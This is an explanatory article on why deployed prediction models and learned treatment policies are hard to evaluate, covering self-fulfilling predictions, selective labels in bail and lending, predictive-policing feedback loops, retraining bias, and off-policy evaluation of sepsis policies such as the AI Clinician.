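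A randomised trial can directly measure the average effect of offering software, because it counts everyone who was offered it. Suppose a school district gives an AI tutor to a randomly chosen half of its schools. At the end of the year, average scores in the two halves barely differ, and the logs show that few pupils ever opened the tutor.

Such a result would mean that giving ordinary pupils access to the tutor had done little for them, which a report on the keenest users would not reveal. The tutor could still help a pupil who works with it every week, because when few pupils use a tool, even a large benefit for them barely changes the average.

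### When software decides who gets help

Doctors and teachers rarely write down all their reasons for choosing one person over another, but a risk model's rule can be known exactly. If the software sends an alert whenever a score passes 0.6, the score is the only reason for the alert, and every input to the score is in the computer. An analyst who has the score doesn't have to worry that the alert depended on something about the patient that the records leave out. The operator does have to save the inputs, the model version and the threshold used at the time.

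A fixed threshold also removes the comparison group. Every patient with a score of 0.8 gets an alert, so there is no untreated patient with the same score to compare them with. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap. Doctors' inconsistency is a problem for patients, but it leaves some similar cases untreated. With a strict rule, treated and untreated patients are similar only near the threshold.

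Even when the rule is known, the model may not have found the cases by itself, because its inputs may include signs that staff were already worried. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes this problem in the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used alert. The model's reported accuracy was 87%, but it fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. The 115 inputs to Bayesian Health's device also include procedures, medications and requests for specialist advice. An alert based on such information will often reach patients whose care is already under way and who are likely to get prompt treatment with or without the alert.

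When people decide whether to act on an alert, their unrecorded reasons again affect which patients get the intervention. A nurse may act on one alert because the patient looks grey and leave another because the ward is full. The rule that triggered the alert explains neither decision. An analyst who groups patients by the nurse's response therefore loses the one advantage the software provided, which was a known rule for who gets an alert.

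In customer service, the way cases are assigned often makes the AI look better than it is. Suppose an AI agent and the human team are equally good, solving 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones. The agent passes most hard cases to people, so 90% of the cases it keeps are easy, compared with 30% of those that people handle. The agent's success rate is then 86% and the human team's is 62%. The bias runs the other way when doctors give a treatment to the sickest patients, which makes the treatment look worse than it is. This difference is one reason why reports on AI so often overestimate its success.

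It is fairer to compare every case that met the system's rule, regardless of what anyone did next, with cases that met the same rule where the system was not in use. Taj and colleagues describe such an evaluation of the Advance Alert Monitor, the deterioration model whose alerts Schuler and colleagues counted in three ways. Nineteen hospitals introduced the programme at different times, and the researchers compared 15,487 hospital stays that reached the alert threshold where it was running with 28,462 that reached the threshold where it had not yet started.

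Mortality within 30 days was 16% lower, in relative terms, where the programme was running (interval 10% to 22%). The analysis counted every patient above the threshold, so nurses' decisions about individual alerts could not create this difference by changing which patients were compared. The reviewers still rated the study at moderate risk of bias because hospitals that started early may have had better computer systems or larger emergency response teams.

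## Data shaped by the system's own actions

Operators who lack a fair comparison group often monitor the accuracy of the model's predictions instead, because that is easier. They check whether the patients with high predicted risks were the ones who deteriorated, and take good figures as a sign that the system works. But most risk models forecast what will happen under the care patients used to get. Once staff act on the forecasts, the recorded outcomes are partly a result of the forecasts. Computer scientists call this performative prediction, a term Perdomo and colleagues coined in 2020. Because of it, a system can look accurate while doing harm, or look faulty while helping.

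### Predictions that make themselves true

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its dying patients and wants to treat fewer of them, because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and reserves the therapy for patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the therapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients it was helping.

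To put numbers on this, take 100 patients with each kind of tumour.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with a slow-growing tumour | 70% | 70% |
| Survival with a fast-growing tumour | 50% | 20% |
| Survivors among all 200 patients | 120 | 90 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The AUC, a standard measure of how well a model separates cases, is the chance that a random survivor had a better prediction than a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. When a model makes only two different predictions, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors with the better prediction and the share of deaths with the worse one. After the change, 70 of 90 survivors had the better prediction and 80 of 110 patients who died had the worse one, so the AUC rose to 0.75 even though the new rule caused 30 more deaths.

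A rise in AUC can also be a good sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a rise means in a simple case with two kinds of patient, a constant patient mix, and a treatment that previously went to either everyone or no one.

| Who gets the treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
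| Patients with the best outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at the highest risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at the highest risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The cancer centre is in the top row, and a hospital alert that triggers a new treatment is in the bottom row. There, an effective treatment lowers the AUC by bringing high-risk patients' outcomes closer to everyone else's.

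The researchers also ran a numerical experiment on invented populations and found that harmful policies could raise the AUC, sometimes by more than 0.1, without extreme treatment effects. The experiment used no patient data, so it doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals.

Retraining can entrench the harm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients whom a model gives at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives 9% to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, the prediction falls to 0%. ECMO might meanwhile have improved enough to save some of these patients, but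 the hospital couldn't learn this from its records because none of them received it.

### What calibration can reveal

A model is calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a 50% chance of survival, half survive. A calibration check would have caught the problem at the cancer centre, because the model predicted 50% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survived. For each kind of patient,

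change in survival = change in the share treated × effect of treatment on survival

For fast-growing tumours, the share treated fell from 1 to 0 and the effect was 30 points, which gives a fall of 30 points.

A model that was calibrated at the start stays calibrated only if this product is zero for both kinds of patient, which means that for each kind, either the treatment didn't change or the change made no difference to the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions.

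This follows from assumptions that again include only two kinds of patient and an unchanged patient mix. With more kinds of patient, several may share the same prediction, and a gain for some could cancel a loss for others. The model would then stay calibrated even though its deployment had greatly affected patients' outcomes.

"Useful" also refers only to the outcome the model predicts. In the paper's example, radiotherapy doesn't affect survival in patients with slow-growing tumours. If the centre had withheld it from those patients instead, survival would have stayed at 70% and 50% and the model would have remained perfectly calibrated, but 100 people would have avoided the side effects. Still, an operator can't cite stable calibration as evidence that a system improved the outcome it predicts.

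### Predictions that defeat themselves

Most alerts are meant to prevent the event they predict. A model might flag 100 of 1,000 patients, where 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would deteriorate without any response. The more of those 40 cases staff prevent, the worse the model looks.

| Deteriorations prevented among flagged patients | Flagged patients who deteriorate | Deteriorations that the model flagged |
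|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 80% |
| Half | 20% | 67% |
| 90% | 4% | 29% |

In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) used the records of a published hospital model to simulate clinicians treating some flagged patients and preventing some of the bad outcomes. When they tested the model against the altered records, its AUC fell as treatment became more common and more effective, although its predictions had not changed. In a separate simulation, the apparent share of events the model caught was off by about 40% of its true value when the intervention rate rose by 16 percentage points.

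Here the system's assessment is too low, and an operator who believes it may withdraw a model that is saving lives. But a vendor can also use this argument to excuse a bad model, so it should be checked against the numbers. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that it may help explain the poor results of the Epic Sepsis Model in an outside test. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis. If the model could really catch 60 of every 100 cases, its alerts would have had to prevent 40 of those 60 to produce that miss rate, leaving 20 caught and 40 missed. Few people would expect alerts to prevent two-thirds of the sepsis they detect, so successful prevention is unlikely to be the main explanation.

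Outcomes among unflagged patients are a better guide. Ansari and colleagues show that if a model affects care only through its alerts, the alerts don't change how often unflagged patients deteriorate. In the example, this rate stays at 10 in 900 however well staff respond to the alerts. A rise in the rate suggests that the model is missing more cases or that the hospital is admitting sicker patients.

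### Retraining on the results

When a model's accuracy seems to drop, people usually retrain it on recent data. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) explains why this can be dangerous. In one example, a model shows that a drug raises the risk of an emergency admission, so doctors take patients off it.

Suppose the risk of an emergency admission is 30% on a drug and 10% without it, and doctors stop the drug for 80% of the patients taking it. Of the patients the model recorded as taking the drug, 14% now need an emergency admission. A new model trained on those records and outcomes will estimate that the drug adds 4 percentage points of risk rather than 20. Doctors who trust the new estimate may start prescribing the drug again.

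Repeated retraining can make predictions alternate between high and low. For example, some patients might have a 40% risk of deteriorating without treatment and a 10% risk with it, in a hospital that treats anyone whose predicted risk is at least 20%. The original model predicts 40%, so staff treat these patients and 10% deteriorate. The retrained model predicts 10%, so staff stop treating them and 40% deteriorate. The next model will predict 40% again. Each new model fits the latest records perfectly, but with every second model, staff leave these patients untreated.

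If staff respond more gradually, the predictions can settle. Suppose the actual risk is 40% minus half of the predicted risk. Successive models will predict 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and so on, approaching 26.7%. In general, Liley and colleagues write each prediction as a function h of the one before it:

next prediction = h(current prediction)

A higher prediction brings more treatment and therefore a lower risk, so h slopes downward and has exactly one point where the prediction equals the resulting risk. If the slope there is −1 or steeper, the predictions end up alternating between two values unless they start at that point. In the gradual example, the slope is −0.5, so the predictions converge to that point.

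The model's prediction of 26.7% correctly matches the risk that remains after staff have responded to it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model stable, which they distinguish from optimal. Staff can't tell from the 26.7% figure that these patients would face a 40% risk if treatment stopped. Liley and colleagues prove that even when predictions settle, staff who use them to allocate limited treatment generally won't prevent as much harm as they could.

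Akhil Vaid and colleagues used records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two American hospitals to simulate how acting on a model's predictions affects models trained later. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that a model that predicted deaths lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining, so it raised more false alarms. In another simulation, the hospital used a model that predicted kidney injury before training a new model to predict deaths, and the new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so patients with the same warning signs became more likely to survive.

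When the researchers used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A hospital may therefore make a model less accurate without ever acting on that model's predictions. Vaid called this a "model-eat-model world" in University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* and recommended that hospitals track which patients' care a prediction has influenced. The simulations relied on assumptions about how clinicians would respond, so the loss of accuracy in a real hospital could be larger or smaller.

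### Outcomes that nobody sees

Some decisions determine whether anyone learns the outcome. American judges decide whether a defendant may go home until the trial, often with the help of a tool that predicts who will miss a court date. Over 60% of the US population lives in places that use such tools, according to Liu and colleagues. If the judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have come to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision selects which cases get an outcome, or label.

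The gap can be large. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) reports that judges in one large set of cases released 69% of defendants without bail, and 15% of these missed court. The judges set bail for the other 31%, of whom 45% eventually got out and 9% missed court. Of all defendants, about 17% stayed in jail and 13% missed court. If everyone had been released, the share who missed court could have been anywhere from 13% to 30%.

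An analyst might assume that the jailed defendants would have behaved like those who got out after a judge set bail, 20% of whom missed court. That would put the overall share who miss court at about 16.5%. But people who can raise bail money may differ from people who can't, and they stand to lose it if they don't appear. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that all methods of filling in the missing outcomes depend on assumptions that nobody can verify. Recording jailed defendants as people who reliably come to court would be even worse, because it would count missing outcomes as successes.

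Selective labels can make a model look safer than it is. For example, a judge might see defendants with identical criminal records, half of whom have family in the courtroom. The judge releases that half, and 10% of them miss court. The judge jails the other half, 40% of whom would have missed court. A model given the criminal records but not the family information will predict a 10% risk for everyone, and testing it on past releases will confirm that figure. If the court then releases everyone with that record, 25% will miss court.

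*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) identifies this kind of private information as a central difficulty in lending as well as in bail. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it offers a loan and the applicant accepts. It therefore discovers that its model wrongly approved someone when the borrower defaults, but gets no such evidence when the model wrongly rejects someone. If the model underrates a whole group of applicants so badly that none gets a loan, new repayment data will never correct the error.

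An operator can sometimes check one kind of disagreement between a tool and a human decision-maker. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares a bail tool's recommendations with judges' decisions in Wisconsin. When the two disagreed, the tool was usually harsher. If the tool recommends cash bail and the judge releases the defendant without it, the court can see how the defendant behaved, but when the tool is more lenient than the judge, the court can't see how the defendant would have behaved under the tool's recommendation.

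Medicine has a version of this problem called "verification bias". Doctors usually order a biopsy only after a suspicious test result, so they rarely discover the cancers that the test missed. Statisticians were already writing about this bias in 1983, according to *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024).

### Patrols and crime counts

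In policing, the missing outcomes can affect the next decision. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but the city has recorded 60 past crimes in A and 40 in B. Each day, software sends the only patrol to one of them, with a probability equal to that district's share of the recorded crimes. The patrol finds a crime on 10% of its visits to either district. The table shows the expected results over the next 10,000 days.

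| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes on record at the start | 60 | 40 |
| Patrols | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| New crimes found | 600 | 400 |
| Crimes found per 100 patrols | 10 | 10 |

The software predicted that 60% of recorded crimes would be in district A, and 60% were. The prediction would look accurate to anyone who checked it against the records, although only half of all crime occurs in A. If the software instead sent the patrol to whichever district had more crimes on record, it would never send it to district B.

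*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models predictive policing as drawing balls from an urn, with one colour for each district. The software draws a ball to choose which district to patrol and adds another of the same colour if the patrol finds a crime. When two districts have equal crime, their long-run shares of patrols depend on the starting counts of recorded crime and on luck. If both start with one recorded crime, every split is equally likely, so either district is as likely to end up with about 1% of the patrols as with about 50%.

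When crime rates differ, the district with more crime eventually gets all of the patrols, even if a patrol finds a crime on 10% of its visits to one district and 11% of its visits to the other. However, this can take an extremely long time. If each district starts with one recorded crime and we ignore luck, the 11% district will have two-thirds of the patrols after about 3,000 recorded crimes, but 90% only after about 35 billion. With rates of 10% and 20%, the higher-crime district reaches 90% after only about 90 recorded crimes. For districts with similar crime rates, the starting records and early luck are therefore a bigger practical concern than a complete runaway.

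Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop, because people can report crimes whether or not a patrol is nearby. Suppose the crime rates in two districts are 10% and 20%, half of the weight in the data comes from residents' reports, and those reports reflect the true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues' formula then gives the second district 73% of the patrols in the long run, compared with its 67% share of the crime. If residents of one district trust the police less and report fewer crimes, the reports will understate crime there, which adds a separate error.

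These results come from a mathematical model and simulations. An earlier simulation by Lum and Isaac was closer to real policing. It applied the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial product, to Oakland crime records and an artificial population of drug users based on health surveys. When the algorithm's data included crimes found by the patrols it had directed, it kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the simulated rate of drug crime. Neither study measured what happened in a city that used the software.

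Adjusting the data can break the loop. In the two-district example, dividing the crimes found by the number of patrols is enough, because it gives 10 crimes per 100 patrols in both districts. This works only if the software keeps sending some patrols to each district.

### Measuring accuracy while the system is running

An operator could test how well a model predicts untreated outcomes using only people who did not get the intervention. This avoids counting prevented events as false alarms, but these people are an unusual group. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, point out that untreated patients disproportionately have low predicted risks. Even among flagged patients, staff tend to treat those who look worst.

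For example, suppose that an alert flags 100 patients. Of these, 50 look ill, and 60% of them would deteriorate without treatment. The other 50 look well, and 20% of them would deteriorate without treatment, so the alert is right for 40% of flagged patients. Staff treat 80% of those who look ill and 20% of those who look well. That leaves 10 untreated patients who look ill, of whom 6 deteriorate, and 40 who look well, of whom 8 deteriorate. Among untreated patients, the alert seems to be right only 28% of the time.

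Weighting can correct this by letting each untreated patient stand in for similar patients who got treatment. The weight is 1 divided by the probability of going untreated.

| | Untreated patients | Weight | Weighted patients | Weighted deteriorations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look ill | 10 | 5 | 50 | 30 |
| Look well | 40 | 1.25 | 50 | 10 |

The weighted total is 40 deteriorations among 100 patients, which gives the correct rate of 40%. But weighting works only if the hospital recorded which patients looked ill. It also requires overlap, meaning that some patients of each kind got the intervention and some did not. A fixed rule prevents this. If a hospital offers follow-up calls to every patient who scores above 10 on a readmission index, there are no patients above 10 who weren't offered a call.

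The law can have the same effect. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. Reweighting the data on released defendants can't show how these people would have behaved if released. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* develops methods for estimating a range of possible accuracy instead of a single figure, which better reflects the uncertainty when important information is missing.

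Ansari and colleagues propose adding the prevented events back in. For a model that acts only through its alerts,

true hit rate of alerts = observed hit rate + (events prevented ÷ alerts)

In the earlier example, when staff prevented half of the deteriorations, the observed hit rate was 20%. The alerts had prevented 20 events, so the corrected rate is 20% + 20 ÷ 100, or 40%. The method recovered the true accuracy in simulations. In practice, the operator has to estimate how many events the alerts prevented, and confounding by indication can bias that estimate. An operator with a trustworthy estimate would already know how much good the system did, and would have less need to judge it by its accuracy.

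### Using both arms of a trial

A randomised trial avoids these difficulties because chance decides who gets the intervention. The control arm is therefore a fair sample of all the patients, and the operator can test the model on it without weighting. But this test leaves out the treated arm, which is often half or more of the data.

*Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) first shows why the operator can't simply average the AUCs from the two arms. Suppose a model's true AUC for predicting readmissions is 0.70, and 20% of patients would be readmitted without a follow-up call. Calls reduce the risk by 10 percentage points for patients in the top half of the model's ranking and don't help the others. The paper's formula implies an AUC of about 0.65 in the treated arm, so the average for two equal arms is about 0.68. A slightly worse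 model could have a higher average if its ranking were less related to who benefits from a call.

Their method, nuisance parameter weighting, instead estimates which treated patients would have returned to hospital without the call. It does this in two ways and averages the results. The first uses the control arm to estimate each treated patient's risk without a call. A patient with a 30% risk counts as 0.3 of a readmission and 0.7 of a non-readmission, whatever happened. The second starts from the actual outcome and removes the estimated effect of the call. If a patient stayed out of hospital and the call reduced the risk by an estimated 10 percentage points, that patient counts as 0.1 of a readmission and 0.9 of a non-readmission.

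The researchers applied this method to a trial of follow-up calls with 1,518 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, to test whether a newer model from Epic predicted readmissions better than LACE, the index the hospital was using. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result in favour of Epic, they needed data from about 200 trial patients with their method, compared with more than 1,000 when they used the control arm alone.

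That saving doesn't by itself show that the method gives the right answer, because the biased average of the two arms also needed fewer patients than the control arm alone, only about 500. Better evidence comes from tests in which the researchers knew the truth. One used 15,806 records of urinary infections that laboratories had tested for resistance to two antibiotics, so both possible outcomes were available. The researchers hid one outcome for each patient to imitate a trial. With samples of up to 1,000, their method ranked models more accurately than the control arm alone did.

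The method's accuracy depends on its estimates of each patient's risk and benefit, which can be poor in a small trial. It also evaluates one risk model partly by its agreement with another. If both models fail to account for the same warning sign, data from the treated arm will do little to reveal the error.

Trial data can also help when a hospital retrains its model. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, warn that three common ways of handling past treatment can mislead doctors: ignoring it, adding it as another predictor, or using only patients who had a particular treatment. They recommend that models estimate the risk under each treatment a doctor is considering. For the patients whose predictions kept swinging between 40% and 10%, such a model would give a risk of 40% without treatment and 10% with it, so staff would have no reason to stop treating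 them.

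## Estimating a policy's value from logged decisions

A model that estimates a patient's risk under each treatment can also recommend the one with the lowest risk. That makes it a policy, and its developers will want to know how patients would do if doctors followed it, but they usually have only records of what doctors actually did. Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well one policy would do using data collected under another. It can work well for single decisions that software made partly at random, but for long courses of medical treatment it has produced some implausibly good estimates.

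### Three estimators

Suppose a support system logs 1,000 cases. For each one, it records the information it had about the customer, whether it sent reply A or reply B, and whether the reply solved the problem. It chose replies at random, and the probability of sending B, called B's propensity, was 0.1 in every case. B solved the problem for 30 of the 100 customers who got it. The operator wants to know the value of the policy "always send B", meaning the success rate if every customer got B.

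Importance weighting is a general form of the weighting that lets untreated patients stand in for similar treated ones. It uses the cases in which the old system happened to do what the new policy would do:

weight = new policy's probability of the logged action ÷ propensity of the logged action

estimated value = sum of (weight × outcome) ÷ number of cases

Every B case has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10, and every A case has a weight of 0. The estimate is therefore 30 × 10 ÷ 1,000, or 0.30.

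This equals the plain success rate for B because the system assigned B entirely at random. If it had sent B mostly to easy cases, the weights would have corrected for that, as they do when staff treat the patients who look worst.

Weighting has a cost in precision, which the effective sample size measures:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

In the example this is (100 × 10)² ÷ (100 × 10²), or 100. The log has 1,000 cases, but the estimate is only about as precise as one from 100 cases, with a 95% interval from roughly 21% to 39%.

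The direct method fits a model, q, that predicts the outcome of any action in any case. The analyst applies it to the actions the new policy would take:

estimated value = average of q(case, new policy's action)

Estimating a policy's value from a model's predicted outcomes uses every case and is usually less noisy, but any error in the model carries over into the estimate. If the model wrongly predicts that B solves 50% of problems, the estimate is 0.50.

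The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and corrects them with the weighted cases:

estimated value = average of [q(case, new policy's action) + weight × (outcome − q(case, logged action))]

The model predicted 50 successes among the 100 B cases and there were 30, so the estimate is 0.50 + 10 × (30 − 50) ÷ 1,000, or 0.30 again. If the model had correctly predicted 30 successes, the correction would have been zero even with wrong propensities. The name comes from this property: either a correct model or correct propensities are enough. When both are wrong, the estimate is generally wrong too. For example, if the model predicted 50 successes and the log mistakenly gave B's propensity as 20%, the weight would be 5 and the estimate 0.40.

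None of this helps if the old system never sent B.

| | B sent in 10% of cases | B never sent |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.30 | No cases to weight |
| Direct method | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Doubly robust | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Without any B cases, the true value could be anything from 0 to 1. The direct method still gives a number, because a model can extrapolate from other replies that resemble B, and the doubly robust estimator gives the same number because there are no B cases to correct it with. An operator who sees 0.50 in a report can't tell which column it came from. Off-policy evaluation therefore requires overlap, but only for the actions the new policy would take.

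### Long sequences of decisions

In intensive care, doctors adjust treatment many times before anyone knows whether the patient will live. The weight of a patient's whole history is the product of the weights at each step. If the new policy recommends only one action at each step, the product is zero whenever the doctors did something different at even one step.

Suppose doctors agree with the new policy half of the time at each step. About one 20-step history in a million will then match the policy completely (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). A database of 20,000 patients will probably contain no match, and the formula will give an estimated survival rate of zero. If it contains one matching patient, who survived, that patient has a weight of about a million and the estimated survival rate is 5,200%. Statisticians call the method unbiased because its estimates average out to the truth over many imaginary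 databases, but the estimate from a single database can still be this far off.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases, which keeps the estimate within the possible range. If only one patient matches, the estimate is that patient's outcome. This looks more reasonable than 5,200% but contains no more information.

### Sepsis policies learned from hospital records

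Much of the evidence about these problems comes from attempts to learn how to treat sepsis. Doctors disagree about how much intravenous fluid to give and when to start vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Researchers have tried to find a better policy from old patient records using reinforcement learning, a family of methods for finding the sequence of actions that earns the highest total reward.

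Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, examined such policies using records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour intervals and each of the two treatments into five dose levels, which gave 25 possible actions per interval. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not.

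The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all such patients get aggressive treatment and many die anyway, so aggressive treatment is associated with poor results in the records. Almost no very sick patients in the records got little treatment, so there is almost no evidence that it would be worse. Suppose that 70% of these patients would die with little treatment and 45% die with aggressive treatment. If only ten got little treatment, there is about a 5% chance that four or fewer of them died, which would make little treatment look better. An algorithm that compares 25 actions in hundreds of kinds of patient will find many such chance results.

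*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work showing that learned outcome models also overestimate the results of combinations of patient and action that are missing from the records. This can happen even if the recorded decisions were the best possible. Because the learning method chooses the action with the highest predicted result, it builds these overestimates into the policy. If the analyst then evaluates the policy with the same kind of model, the evaluation repeats the error.

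Gottesman and colleagues give a formula that makes the resulting optimism easy to see. Later rewards count for slightly less, by a factor of 0.95 per interval, and the average stay was 13 intervals, so

value ≈ 0.95¹³ × (100 × share who survive − 100 × share who die)

In this group 21% of patients died, which gives the doctors' policy a value of about 30. If nobody died, the value would be about 51. The model-based estimate for the learned policy was about 50, which amounts to predicting that better doses of two treatments would eliminate death from sepsis. Some estimates were near 70. Under the formula, a value that high would require no deaths and stays of about 7 intervals instead of 13 (fewer than 6, according to the paper).

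Importance weighting avoided this optimism but could use very few patients' records. Of the 3,855 patients in the test data, an average of 25 had a history that matched the learned policy throughout. These patients were also unusual, staying for an average of 3.7 intervals. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients, because doctors don't always choose that action.

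With so few patients, the ranking of policies depended on the estimator. A doubly robust estimator suggested that the learned policy was better than the doctors', but its estimate included some of its model's upward bias. With a version of weighted importance sampling that used no model, this advantage disappeared, and the policy that seemed best was never to give any patient fluids or vasopressors.

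For example, suppose 80 of 100 patients are moderately ill and 20 are severely ill. Of the moderately ill patients, 5% die whether or not they get drugs. Of the severely ill patients, 40% die with drugs and 80% die without them. Doctors give drugs to half of the moderately ill patients and all of the severely ill ones.

| Policy | Estimated survival | True survival |
|---|---|---|
| What doctors did | 88% | 88% |
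| Never give drugs | 95% | 80% |

Only 40 patients were treated as the policy "never give drugs" would treat them. All 40 were moderately ill, and 95% of them survived. Every severely ill patient received drugs, so no weighting of the 40 can show how the severely ill would fare without drugs. The estimate therefore leaves out the patients for whom the policy would be disastrous.

### The AI Clinician

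The best-known policy of this kind is the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston and used weighted importance sampling to test it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). On a scale from −100 to 100, the median estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' policy and 84.5 for the AI's. The AI Clinician generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Wighton announced the result for Imperial College London in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

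The formula that revealed the optimistic models can also convert these values into mortality rates. The AI Clinician's rewards shrank by 1% per interval, and its developers later reported that patient histories in the Boston data averaged 14.4 intervals. If stays in the test hospitals were about as long, a policy under which nobody died would have a value of about 87. The doctors' 56.9 then corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% that those hospitals recorded, and the AI's 84.5 to between 1% and 2%. If the AI's estimate were right, changing the doses of fluids and vasopressors would prevent about nine in ten deaths. No sepsis treatment is nearly that effective, so the estimate is very likely wrong.

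The test went badly wrong despite covering 79,073 admissions, because a few patients can have most of the weight. The developers knew that a policy with only one permitted action would match very few histories, so they evaluated a softened version that takes the recommended action 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% over the remaining actions. This gives every patient some weight, but often very little. With 24 other actions, each has a probability of about 0.04%, so one disagreement divides a patient's weight by about 2,400 if doctors were equally likely to take either action. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients received the recommended action every time and the other 990 had one disagreement each. All 1,000 have a weight above zero, but the effective sample size is about 11.

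The paper's other main evidence was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the AI's recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, had found the same pattern when they graphed mortality this way for their own learned policy. They got similar curves for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never gave any. The pattern again reflects confounding by indication, since sicker patients get higher doses and die more often. Most recommended doses are small compared with the highest doses doctors give, so the gap between the recommended and actual dose depends mainly on how much the patient got.

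### The critics and the reply

Jeter and colleagues published the most detailed criticism, *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). The developers replied the following month in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). Two of Jeter's coauthors, Nemati and Shashikumar, later ran the coin-flip test of the TREWS study.

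The critics built their own version of the system and found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. The developers replied that weighted importance sampling discards everyone who got a drug, so it evaluates the no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients. This explanation is correct, and it implies that the estimator can greatly overrate a policy. They argued that the AI Clinician can't have benefited in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. But any policy that matches few complete patient histories could happen to match those of unusually fortunate patients, even if it doesn't withhold drugs.

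The developers had a better answer on rare actions. They had removed any transition that appeared fewer than five times in the data, and in 513 of the model's 750 patient states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This should prevent the most unusual recommendations, but it does little to make the evaluation more reliable, because the evaluation depends on whole sequences of actions. Even if doctors took the recommended action half of the time at each step, a 14-step history would match the model's recommendations throughout only once in about 16,000.

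The developers also used their model of patients to simulate the doctors' policy, and 22.47% of the simulated patients died, compared with 22.5% in reality. But the records contain many examples of the treatments doctors usually chose, so this accuracy is no evidence that the model would be accurate about treatments they seldom chose.

Some of the criticism was weak. Jeter and colleagues used only 5,366 patients, all of whom got both treatments, so their results don't show that the original analysis fails to reproduce. They also presented one patient for whom their own model made odd recommendations, but the developers reasonably objected that a single case from a different model proves little. The developers themselves pointed out a flaw in the graph of doses and deaths, which would count a patient as a perfect match if they got a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little.

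Both sides agreed that nobody should use the system on patients yet. The developers said it was "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device and called for prospective trials.

*Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) introduced AI Clinician II, which scored higher than both doctors and the original AI Clinician under three off-policy estimators. But the researchers limited each patient's importance weight only to between 10⁻³⁰ and 10¹⁰, so one patient could still count 10⁴⁰ times as much as another. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), which rebuilt the original system on newer data, concluded that reliable benchmarks "remain elusive" for later versions, whose evaluation also depends on off-policy methods.

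### Which errors favour the new policy

A small effective sample size makes an estimate noisy, but doesn't by itself favour the new policy, as long as there is overlap and the propensities are right. Noise leads to an upward bias when somebody compares many policies and keeps the one with the best score. The AI Clinician, for example, was the best of 500 candidates. A larger database would reduce the noise but would not remove errors caused by how the records describe treatment.

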